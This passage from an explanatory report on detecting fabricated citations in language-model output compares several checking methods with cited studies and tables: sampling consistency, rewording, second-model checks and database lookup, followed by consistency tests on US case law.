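Sampling ten times removes nearly all the fabrications that vary from sample to sample. Further sampling leaves the fabricated share of the remaining citations at one in eleven, because it removes repeated fabrications and memorised real citations at the same rate.

The OATML group limits its claims for semantic entropy to errors that change when you ask the same question again. It lists three kinds of error that the method won't catch: false facts or bad reasoning that a model learned in training, training that doesn't carry over to a new setting, and deliberate deception. The group thinks these have different mechanisms and need different solutions. On this account, low entropy gives you moderate confidence that an answer is not a "careless error". That is a much weaker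 claim than saying the answer is true.

### Self-consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat a wrong answer. They took a model's answer at temperature zero and then drew 15 samples at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as it, and an inconsistent error if any sample differed. They used Kuhn and colleagues' test to decide whether two answers had the same meaning.

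Requiring all 15 samples to match is strict, since an answer with a probability of 0.95 meets that requirement only 46% of the time. But the low temperature makes repetition more likely. Suppose a model has two one-word candidates, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the leading candidate's probability rises to 0.94, and it appears in all 15 samples 40% of the time, compared with 4% at temperature 1. So some of these self-consistent errors would probably vary across samples at temperature 1, which Agrawal and colleagues used for references.

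The researchers tested models of nine sizes, from a Llama with 1 billion parameters to a Qwen with 72 billion, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or more. The share of errors that a consistency check can't detect therefore grows with model size. For example, if a small model made 40 inconsistent errors and 10 self-consistent ones, and a larger model made 10 of each, that share would rise from 20% to 50%.

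Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one test set, every wrong answer was a self-consistent error, and in the other, every wrong answer was an inconsistent one. With Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. Averages over the four models and both question sets are similar:

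| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Classifier on internal activity, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on internal activity, trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. Suppose every self-consistent error has zero entropy, as do 90% of right answers. The errors then tie with those answers and look less suspect than the other 10%, which gives an AUROC of 0.45.

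The other detectors' losses are more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee them. Average token probability did little better than guessing on self-consistent errors, presumably because a model that gives the same answer 15 times usually assigns it a high probability. The classifiers did best, but users of hosted chatbots can't run them because they have no access to the model's internal activity. The classifiers' results suggest that this activity differs between a repeated error and a known fact, though less clearly than between an inconsistent error and a known fact.

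Consistent answers are also a poor reason to choose a model. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared models on a collection of known medical mistakes. After accounting for medical knowledge, the more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to the mistakes. Within a single model, however, consistency on a medical concept did not predict vulnerability on that concept, so the finding doesn't mean that a model's most consistent answers are its worst.

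### Reasoning and repeated errors

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether this makes their wrong answers more alike. Althoubi used Qwen3, which can answer with reasoning on or off while its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't settle the question, because the two usually differ in training and size as well.

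Althoubi used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters and drew eight samples per problem at temperature 0.6. The problems came from three sets of mathematics questions (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice tests (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro). The measure was a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

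Here $n$ is the number of wrong samples for a problem, and $n_a$ is the number that give the wrong answer $a$. Suppose two of the eight samples are right and six are wrong. If four of the six give the same answer and the other two each give a different one, the index is $(4 \times 3)/(6 \times 5) = 0.4$. The index is the pairwise agreement among only the wrong answers. It is 0 if they all differ and 1 if they are all the same.

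| Question set | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, the 8B model also gave fewer distinct answers with reasoning (339) than without (522). The multiple-choice figures are high partly because there are few wrong options to choose from. GPQA-Diamond questions have three wrong options, so two wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time.

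Reasoning also lets models solve many problems outright, so the errors in the two settings come from different problems. To control for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems with at least two wrong answers in each setting. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left. Several of the individual differences are within the margin of error, so the evidence is mainly the consistency of the rise.

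Repeated errors probably became rarer overall with reasoning, even though they made up a larger share of the errors that remained. On average, the share of problems with fewer than half the samples right fell from 36.9% without reasoning to 13.6% with it, a factor of 2.7, while the collision index rose by a factor of only about 1.4. Agreement also remained a good guide to correctness. For the 8B model on MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.95 without reasoning and 0.92 with it.

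Token probabilities were less dependable. Althoubi combined six signals into one detector. For the 8B model, the detector treated a higher probability for the final answer as evidence that the answer was wrong when reasoning was on, but right when reasoning was off. One explanation is that the reasoning has already largely determined the answer, so the final probability measures how strongly the reasoning favors that answer.

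Althoubi also reports a 2026 study by Ding, in which GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed with each other more than the other models' did. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4.1 was still wrong on 48% of the questions where agreement was above 0.8. That figure is approximate because the data came from separate runs by students, who did not record the exact model versions. When Ding shuffled the answer options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement came from a preference for a position in the list. The same could happen if you asked a model several times which of four author lists belongs to a title and kept the lists in the same order.

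All these tests used questions with short answers, and none used citations. A citation also has to be recalled, and a chain of reasoning that can expose a mistake in algebra can't supply a page number the model never learned. With citations, reasoning might therefore make wrong answers more alike without making them much rarer.

### Why a model settles on a false answer

Tan and colleagues leave the causes open. They suggest widespread misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but tested neither.

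*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) provides direct evidence that later training makes answers less varied. Liu drew ten samples per question from two versions of Qwen3-14B, one trained only to predict text and the other trained further to be an assistant. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into a single group for 1.0% of questions with the text-prediction version and 28.5% with the assistant. The effect was much weaker in other model families, at 5.5% for a small Llama assistant and 1.0% for a Mistral one. In one family, Liu traced most of the loss of variety to the stage in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

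These figures include right answers, so they aren't rates of repeated error, but they do show that agreement can increase without knowledge increasing. In Liu's main test, all the sampled answers fell into one group for 40% of the TruthfulQA questions. Sampling-based scores had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on those questions, because every question got the same score. Average per-token uncertainty was still slightly informative, with an AUROC of 0.60.

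In a medical test example from *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), Llama3-8B and its instruction-trained version make the same error, but only the instruction-trained version consistently gives the same wrong answer. The paper distinguishes errors that vary, which hide the model's uncertainty behind a confident tone, from persistent errors, which spread misinformation. Asking the model again would expose a varying error but would seem to confirm a persistent one.

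#### False statements in the training data

A model can also learn a false citation from text that contains it. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title, "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift", in 16 published papers. The real title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". They traced the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, which returned the wrong title. Google Scholar listed 220 citations to the wrong version. A model trained on those papers could repeat the wrong title in every sample, much as it repeats correct titles it has learned.

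Most published fabrications probably don't spread enough for models to repeat them. For the 50 passages from Topaz and colleagues that had contained a fabricated citation in print, the titles the models generated had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the published fabrication, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases. Many of these fabrications may have appeared only once, or too recently for the models to have seen them.

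Famous fabrications are an exception. Court orders, news reports and articles have repeated the citation for *Varghese*, a case that doesn't exist, many times since 2023. A newer model asked for its volume and page might well answer 925 F.3d 1339 every time, because it has memorised the citation. It might also have learned that the case is fake, but a check that compares only page numbers would not reveal this.

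If shared misconceptions were the main cause, different models should repeat the same errors. The evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This may be partly because the Llama model is much larger and knows more of the answers. However, Ding found in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) that confident errors recur across models from different companies.

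#### Famous names and similar titles

A model can also repeat a fabrication because it attaches real authors to an invented title that resembles their work. When Agrawal and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4 about an invented title that resembled a real operations research textbook, it named the textbook's authors each time. Models favour well-known work when they cite, and Niimi notes evidence that this bias is stronger in models than in human authors. An invented title on a subject with one dominant author is therefore especially likely to get a consistent answer.

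Many fabrications resemble real works. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser took the citations counted as hallucinated and grouped them by how closely they matched a database record. Only 6.0% scored below 30 out of 100, which Naser treats as no detectable resemblance to any publication. Another 31% scored between 50 and 64, and Naser describes these as corrupted versions of real titles. The scores probably overstate the connection to real works, since titles on the same subject often share words by chance.

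But a fabrication that blends several real works may not repeat. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) describes a request to GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique. The model returned a reference with author names from one real study, a real journal, a title similar to another paper's, and invented numbers. Another sample could combine different authors, journals and titles from the same field. The model is more likely to repeat a fabrication when a single real work dominates, as the textbook did.

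The prompt can also provide the parts of a fabricated citation. Xu and colleagues named an example paper on the subject in each request for references. All of Grok 4's references on artificial intelligence were false, and most were assembled from the example papers in the prompts. Repeating such a prompt gives the model the same material each time, even in a new session.

#### Temperature and false premises

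Low temperature accounts for only part of the repetition. In Liu's test, the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group was 62% at temperature 0.3, 40% at 1, and 38% at 1.5. Raising a low temperature therefore exposes some disagreement, but much of the agreement remains at any ordinary setting.

The question may also cause the repetition. "On what page does *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* begin?" implies that the case exists and calls for a number. If the question also includes the reporter and year, the model has fewer false answers to choose from, so its guesses are more likely to match. If it includes the cited page, the model may simply copy it.

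Text from earlier in a conversation can have a similar effect. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of hallucination in multi-turn conversations, counts how many incorrect references from a model's first reply appear again in later ones. It hypothesizes that models build on their own earlier mistakes. A lawyer who asks again about a fabricated case in the same chat could therefore get false reassurance.

### How often fabricated citations repeat

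The main reply to this objection is that invented citations usually vary. In the reference lists Xu and colleagues collected, no model's average stability score for fabricated titles exceeded 0.23, where 0 means no title repeats. Naser's audit also supports this reply, since 88.9% of recurring titles matched a real publication.

A model can repeat a few fabricated titles in every run even if its average stability score is low. Suppose it produces 100 fabricated citations over 12 runs. If one title appears in all 12 runs and the other 88 citations are all different, there are 89 distinct titles and the stability score is 0.11. The scores also varied widely between requests. For DeepSeek's fabricated titles, the standard deviation was 0.216, almost as large as the average, so some requests must have produced far more repetition than others.

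Lists of references also probably understate how often an indirect query would fail. A fabricated title recurs in a list only if the model generates it again out of everything else it could cite, whereas an indirect query fixes the title, so only one detail has to recur. Suppose a model's most likely title, first author, journal and year each have an independent probability of 0.9. All four details would match across five samples 12% of the time, but the first author alone would match 59% of the time. An indirect query is in effect a short factual question, so the results of Tan and colleagues are more relevant to it than to a repeated request for sources.

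Some fabricated software packages also recur. Programmers install packages by name from public registries, so a model that writes code can invent a package much as it invents a citation. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five recent models about 40,000 programming prompts each and checked the package names against the registries. All five models invented 104 of the same names. Most inventions are probably less widely shared, since an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of invented names appeared in only one model's output.

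The comparison with citations is loose. A package name may contain only one or two words describing what the software does, so two models can easily arrive at the same one. A paper's title is longer and can vary more. Churilov also asked each model each question only once, so the 104 names recurred across models, not across repeated samples from one model.

The most direct figures for citations come from the small samples that Agrawal and colleagues examined. For two of 60 fabricated titles from GPT-4 and ChatGPT (3%), all three answers agreed completely about the authors. With so few titles, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 12%. Three answers are also more likely to agree by chance than five or ten.

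Even a low rate of repeated fabrication matters when a model produces many citations. If it fabricates 100 out of 1,000 citations and reliably repeats 3% of those fabrications, about three will pass a consistency check however many samples you draw. At 12%, about 12 will. Looking up only the citations with inconsistent answers would miss all of these repeated fabrications.

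## Checks that change the wording, the model or the evidence

Exposing a repeated fabrication requires changing something that all the samples share. The options are to reword the question, ask a different model, or look the citation up.

### Changing the wording

Some repeated errors depend on how you phrase the question. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a model that answered "no" three times when asked whether 3691 is a prime number. Two of the answers falsely added that it is divisible by 7 and 13. But when asked "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?", the same model correctly said that the number is prime. Repeating only the first question would not have revealed the error.

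SAC3 automates this test. It prompts a language model to write several questions with the same meaning as the original, then uses the model to check each one against the original and drops any whose meaning differs. The remaining questions go to the model under test and to a second model, called the verifier. A language model then compares each new question and answer with the original pair, scoring 0 if they are equivalent and 1 if not. The comparison has to include the questions because rewording can reverse the right answer. For example, answering "yes" to "Is *Varghese* a real case?" agrees with answering "no" to "Did someone invent *Varghese*?"

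The final score combines three averages:

$$Z = Z_Q + \lambda\,(Z_M + Z_{QM})$$

$Z_Q$ comes from asking the original model the reworded questions, $Z_M$ from asking the verifier the original question, and $Z_{QM}$ from asking the verifier the reworded questions. The weight $\lambda$ is normally 1, so the score runs from 0 (no disagreement) to 3.

On two sets of open questions, SAC3 had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.77, compared with 0.74 and 0.71 for repeating the original question. On two sets of yes-or-no questions it reached 0.99 and 0.97, but at least one of these sets was very easy. Every number in the prime-number set was prime, and every wrong answer was the same sentence, written by the researchers: "No, it is not a prime number". To detect these wrong answers, SAC3 only needed the model to answer "yes" to most of the reworded questions.

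Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, measured what rewording adds without a second model. Their program writes three paraphrases of a question, discarding any that are nearly identical to the original or too far from it in meaning. It draws eight answers to each paraphrase, groups all 24 by meaning and calculates the entropy. The researchers also improved the grouping, by combining exact matches, embeddings and the entailment test. The table shows the AUROC of each change on questions asked without a supporting passage:

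| Method | SQuAD, Llama 3 8B | SQuAD, Qwen3 14B | TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA, Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| With rewording | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| With better grouping | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| With both | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Rewording the questions alone made little difference on TriviaQA and slightly hurt results on SQuAD. With a better method of grouping the answers, rewording added about 0.05 for Qwen and almost nothing for Llama. A likely explanation is that rewording a question makes the phrasing of the answers more varied, which a weak grouping rule counts as disagreement. This problem should matter less for page numbers, which a program can compare exactly.

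You can test several wordings of a question without drawing more samples by spreading the same number over them. Suppose a model gives a false page number a probability of 0.95 under the original wording and one paraphrase, but only 0.4 under three other paraphrases. If you sample each version once, all five answers contain the false number only 6% of the time ($0.95^2 \times 0.4^3$), compared with 77% if you sample the original question five times.

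Rewording the question helps when its phrasing causes the model to repeat the same answer across samples. A model may favour "yes" under one wording of a direct query, or choose whichever author list comes first. When the wording presupposes that a case exists, the model may also answer as if it does. Asking "Is there a case called *Varghese* in the Federal Reporter, and if so, where?" allows it to answer no. This version might fail a strict test of equivalence with the original question, but it is better for detecting a hallucinated citation.

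Rewording the question is much less likely to expose a false citation when the title or case name causes the model to repeat its answer, because every version of the question has to contain that title or name. A paraphrased question about GPT-4's invented operations research title would still include the words that led the model to the real textbook. Rewording would probably also fail to expose false citations that a model has memorised.

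You could instead reverse the question and ask which case begins at 925 F.3d 1339. If the model invented *Varghese*, there is no particular reason to expect it to give that name again from the numbers alone. But it might also fail to name a real case from its page number, even if it can give the page number from the name. Neither of these studies tested reversed questions or citations.

### Asking a second model

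The main evidence for using a second model comes from Tan and colleagues, who found a 9.6% overlap between the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-14B and those of Llama 3.1 70B. If the same held for citations, a second model would repeat only about one in ten of the fabricated citations that the first model gives consistently.

Tan and colleagues used this to build a detector they call a cross-model probe. The second model doesn't answer the question. It reads the question together with the first model's answer, and a small classifier, trained on labelled answers, uses the second model's internal activity to estimate whether the answer is wrong. A similar classifier does the same with the first model's activity. The final score is a weighted average:

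$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{second}}$$

The researchers chose $\lambda$ using a separate set of labelled answers. Adding the second model raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when the classifiers had been trained on a different question set. This is a large improvement over semantic entropy, which was no better than guessing on these errors, but the probe still ranks many repeated errors below correct answers.

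The benefit of adding a second model depends on which model is used. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, the first model's activity alone gave an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised this to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weight on the first model's activity was zero. The larger models probably help mostly because they know more of the answers, and less because they combine well with the first model.

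A classifier using only the internal activity of the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.874. This suggests a way to check a hosted chatbot, whose internal activity users can't see. You could paste the chatbot's answer into an open model and run the classifier on that model's activity alone. You would need labelled citations to train the classifier and hardware that can run a large model. Each check then takes little compute because the open model reads the answer once, whereas methods that compare both models' answers need 10 to 20 extra answers per question.

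### Calling the second model only for doubtful answers

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) first asked whether better scoring of one model's samples could make a second model unnecessary. They used labelled answers to train a neural network to predict errors from how strongly each sample implied every other. The network did only slightly better than the best existing score. The remaining errors therefore seem to come from the samples themselves, and a better formula for comparing them is unlikely to help much.

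Their own method has two stages. The program draws ten answers from the first model and measures how much they disagree on average. It accepts the answer if disagreement is very low and flags it if disagreement is very high. If disagreement falls in between, the program draws ten answers from a second model and measures how much the two sets disagree.

With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the average gain in AUROC was about 0.10 on two question sets and 0.07 on a third. The table shows how often the program had to call the second model to keep a given share of that gain:

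| Share of the gain kept | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% of questions | 43% | 40% |
| 90% | 83% | 71% | 65% |
| 95% | 87% | 79% | 72% |

So keeping nearly all the benefit saves only 13–28% of the calls. The added computation also depends on the sizes of the two models. If the first has 7 billion parameters and the second has 70 billion, checking every question adds ten times the original computation, and checking half adds five times. A weaker second model could still help, but calling it too often made detection worse.

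This method is badly suited to repeated fabrications, because it never sends answers with very low disagreement to the second model. For citations, it would make more sense to send the unanimous answers to the second model and have a person look up the inconsistent ones straight away. That would take more checking, since most unanimous citations are real.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

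A second model is useful only if it doesn't repeat the first model's error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When both models were wrong, random choice would have made them agree a third of the time, but they agreed substantially more often. One Llama model that accepts images gave the same wrong answer as its text-only relative on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models. This last result is a problem for anyone who picks the two best models available.

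A less accurate second model may lack knowledge of the subject, so it could contradict a real citation. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, and accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. When the models answered other questions in their own words, only about half of the legal rules they cited were correct, and the rest were either the wrong rule or nonexistent.

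The high agreement between pairs of models is compatible with the 9.6% overlap because the two studies measured different things. The chance that a second model repeats an error is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the chance that it then gives the same wrong answer. If the second model gets 80% of the questions right and matches the first model on half of the rest, the overlap is 10%. The agreement rates between pairs of models measure only the second factor. The first was probably small for Llama 3.1 70B, which is much larger than Qwen2.5-14B.

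A fabricated citation has no correct page number, so the second model can only decline, say that the case doesn't exist, or guess. If it guesses, only the second factor offers any protection, so 9.6% may be too optimistic. But two guessed page numbers are less likely to match than two wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, because there are far more than three wrong page numbers to choose from. In Naser's audit, 95.6% of the titles that three or more models named were real, which gives some direct support for comparing models. The greatest risk is probably an invented title that strongly suggests one famous author, because every large model is likely to make that association.

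When models agree on an answer marked wrong, the mistake is sometimes in the reference answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer marked wrong, and in six of those cases the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was right. If several unrelated models contradict a database record, the record is worth checking.

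### Looking the citation up

Unlike the other two remedies, lookup uses evidence that doesn't come from a model's memory. In principle, it catches a fabrication that repeats across samples as easily as one that changes every time.

*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system. The system splits the citation into fields and searches the preprint server arXiv and three large scholarly indexes (Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex). If none has a paper with a similar title, it searches the web. A language model then compares the citation with the closest record and gives a score from 0 to 10, which the program converts into a label of "exact", "minor errors" or "fabricated". A second comparison covers cases where a link leads to a real paper with a very different title.

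The researchers tested it on 792 physics citations. Some were correct, some had small errors that GPT-4o-mini had introduced, and some were wholly invented by the same model. The table gives the average F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, over the three labels:

| System | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, prompted directly | 62.7 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted directly | 68.7 | 81.2 |
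| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted directly | 55.1 | 78.3 |
| CiteCheck | 81.7 | 88.7 |

CiteCheck could still search scholarly indexes when its web search was off, which largely explains why it did so well. Most of its mistakes involved small errors in real references, and its F1 for wholly invented references was 98.3. The invented references were probably easier to recognise than those that models fabricate in ordinary use, because GPT-4o-mini was instructed to include invented names. One title, for example, mentions a nonexistent "HelioTrace Method". Physics is also unusually well indexed, and 85% of the original citations led to arXiv.

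Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, provide a harder test, with 3,356 citations from real manuscripts. Of these, 467 were false, which here includes real papers with seriously wrong details. Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026), in *CITEANCHOR*, later used the same citations to test a lookup system that applies different rules to papers, books and web pages:

| System | False citations caught, of 467 | Real citations flagged, of 2,889 |
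|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompted directly | 366 | 1,379 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted directly | 349 | 756 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted directly | 351 | 412 |
| CiteAudit, with Gemini 3 Flash | 444 | 149 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from memory | 120 | 54 |
| CiteAnchor, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 378 | 54 |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence for lookup because the same model made the judgements in both. With lookup, it caught more than three times as many false citations and raised the same number of false alarms.

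The format of a citation can strongly affect whether GPT-5.2 wrongly flags it. On a separate set of clean database entries, the model wrongly flagged none of 3,586 real citations. On real manuscripts, where references are often incomplete or oddly formatted, it flagged nearly half. Shi and colleagues also found that several models, when used through their web interfaces, did not reliably search even when told to.

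### How lookup goes wrong

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about AI could not be traced to any source. After a reader's question prompted a second audit, İlter withdrew the figure in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The corrected fabrication rate is 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references.

Most of the original error came from extracting references from PDF files. PDF extraction often loses spaces, so the program joined identifiers to the text that followed them, and the resulting strings didn't lead to any work. It also treated pieces of tables and captions as references. Of the 939 citations it had labeled phantoms, 208 matched no reference in the papers' source files, and 652 of the rest led to the cited work once İlter read them correctly. None was a fabrication. The program had also extracted no citations from 16 of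 the papers, which contained nine of the 13 real fabrications.

Even the improved program was poor at locating the fabrications. Before manual review, it marked 49 references as missing from the indexes or carrying another work's identifier, but only five of these were fabricated. It classed the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. İlter found them by reviewing 326 doubtful references, though no second person independently checked those judgements.

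Nine of the 13 citations combined details of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two gave the correct arXiv identifier for the paper they distorted, so anyone who clicked the link would have found a closely related paper. Catching such a citation requires comparing its title and authors with the record, as well as checking that the link works.

Five tools that Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested on 104 references also raised many false alarms:

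| Tool | Problematic references caught, of 33 | Real references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The causes included faulty extraction from PDFs, incomplete records and gaps in the databases. The test used few references, from only three documents, so the ranking of the tools could easily change, but all five flagged more than a quarter of the real references.

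False alarms are a bigger problem when fabrications are rare. CiteAnchor caught 81% of the false citations and flagged 1.9% of the real ones. If it did equally well on 10,000 references, 14 of them fabricated (0.14%), it would catch about 11 of the fabrications and raise about 187 false alarms. On references taken directly from a chatbot, where fabrications are far more common, most of its warnings would be correct.

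Lookup can also accept a fabricated citation that other people have repeated. Tong, Nie and Zhang give the example of "A survey on efficient deployment of large language models", a nonexistent paper that appears in other documents' references. Three other checking methods accepted it, and one of them pointed to a web page that reproduced the title and authors. CiteAnchor rejected it because the arXiv identifier belonged to a different paper and no bibliographic record had the title. A web search for *Varghese* has the same problem because many pages now print its citation. Confirming a citation requires finding the source itself, or a record from someone who holds it.

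### Combining sampling with lookup

Sampling can tell you which citations to look up first, and the lookup then decides whether each one is real. The benefit depends on how many lookups you can do. Take the earlier example of 1,000 citations, 100 of them fabricated, where a consistency check flags 80 of the fabrications and 90 real citations. If you look up the flagged citations first, you find fabrications much sooner:

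| Lookups completed | Fabrications found, random order | Fabrications found, flagged citations first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 47 |
| 170 | 17 | 80 |
| 500 | 50 | 88 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

If you look up every citation, the order in which you check them doesn't affect what you find. Sampling is therefore most useful when each lookup is slow. At three minutes each, 1,000 manual lookups take 50 hours.

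Automated lookups are so cheap that sampling may not save money. Tong, Nie and Zhang estimate the cost of looking up all 3,356 citations at about $12, or 0.36 cents each. If each sample uses 60 tokens for the question and 20 for the answer, five samples cost about 0.05 cents at the prices that Shi and colleagues list for CiteAudit ($0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens). If the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the five samples cost about 1.5 cents, roughly four times as much as the lookup. But lookup can be slower. CiteCheck's searches took an average of 8.7 seconds per citation, and 13 seconds for fabricated ones, because the program tried more sources before giving up.

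A sensible procedure is to automate the lookup where possible and use sampling to order the manual work:

1. Take the references from the original document file if you have it, since PDF extraction introduces errors.
2. Look up every citation automatically and compare the title, authors and identifier with the record. Keep "not found" separate from "could not check", because a failed search says nothing about whether the source exists.
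3. Accept the citations that match a reliable record in every field.
4. For the rest, ask a model several times for a detail such as the first author or first page. Put the citations with the fewest matching samples first.
5. Look these up by hand, in order. If you run out of time, check a random selection of what remains to estimate how many fabrications are left.

If no automated lookup is available, you can start at step 4 with the whole list. Either way, a fabrication repeated in all the samples goes to the end of the queue. The random selection matters because citations there may still be fabricated.

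Sampling will probably rank the leftover references less well than the table suggests, because many of those İlter had to review by hand were theses, blog posts and workshop papers, and a model's answers about obscure sources tend to vary even when the sources are real. Fabrications also cluster, with 11 of the 13 that İlter found coming from two papers, so after finding one it makes sense to check the rest of that document next.

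### Where lookup cannot decide

Some sources, such as unpublished reports, archives and companies' internal documents, are not in any searchable database. The main indexes also cover some fields poorly. İlter found 19 real works that were missing from the indexes the program searched. If the model answers inconsistently about such a source, that is a reason to ask the writer for a copy, but only weak evidence of fabrication, because the source may also be missing from the model's training data.

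Automated checks can also fail because they cannot open a page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes urlhealth, a program that tests web addresses and searches an archive of old pages for any that fail. When three models used it to correct their own citations, fewer than 1% of the addresses in their final answers were confirmed as broken. But the program could not classify 10–20% of them, partly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. The researchers opened 600 unclassified addresses in a real browser and found that 89% were live or merely blocked. A page the program cannot reach is therefore usually real, and sampling can help you choose which ones to open by hand.

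Confidential documents are a related case. Tong, Nie and Zhang point out that a web search sends the citation to an outside company even if you run the language model on your own computer. Sampling from a local model sends nothing out, but open models small enough to run locally tend to contain information about fewer sources.

An index may record that a source exists but not what it contains. For example, it can confirm a paper's authors and year but not whether 30% of the participants improved. You could ask a model several times what the paper found and read the paper if the answers vary or contradict the citation. Consistent answers don't remove the need to read it, because the model may be repeating other people's errors about the paper.

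## Consistency tests on United States case law

US court decisions are useful for testing consistency checks because public records contain the answers to many questions about them, such as which court decided a case or on what page it begins. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of how accurately language models answer such questions. They drew 5,000 cases from each of three levels of the federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals, and the district courts, where most federal cases start. They sent more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. All four models are long out of date, so their error rates are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers' use of repeated answers is still instructive, and a later team has checked some of their results by hand.

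The researchers could check models' answers against a database for nine of the study's 14 question types. These asked whether a case exists, which court decided it, what its citation is, who wrote the majority opinion, whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below, and what year a later decision overruled it. They also asked for a quotation from the opinion, for a precedent it cites, and whether two cases agree. Each model answered each question once at temperature zero. Across all nine types, the share of wrong answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, not counting refusals as wrong.

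The other five types of question covered the facts of a case, how it reached the court, what happened to it afterwards, its core legal question and its central holding (the legal rule that later courts take from it). No database gives these answers in a form that a program can compare. The researchers therefore asked each question twice at temperature 1 and looked for contradictions between the two answers, using 100 cases from each level of court.

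### What a contradiction proves

If two answers about the same holding contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. This argument doesn't assume that a model is more consistent when it is right. Dahl and colleagues were unwilling to assume that, because their own calibration results gave them reason to doubt it. The argument also works in only one direction, since two answers that agree can both be wrong. Counting contradictions therefore gives a lower bound on the hallucination rate $\pi$:

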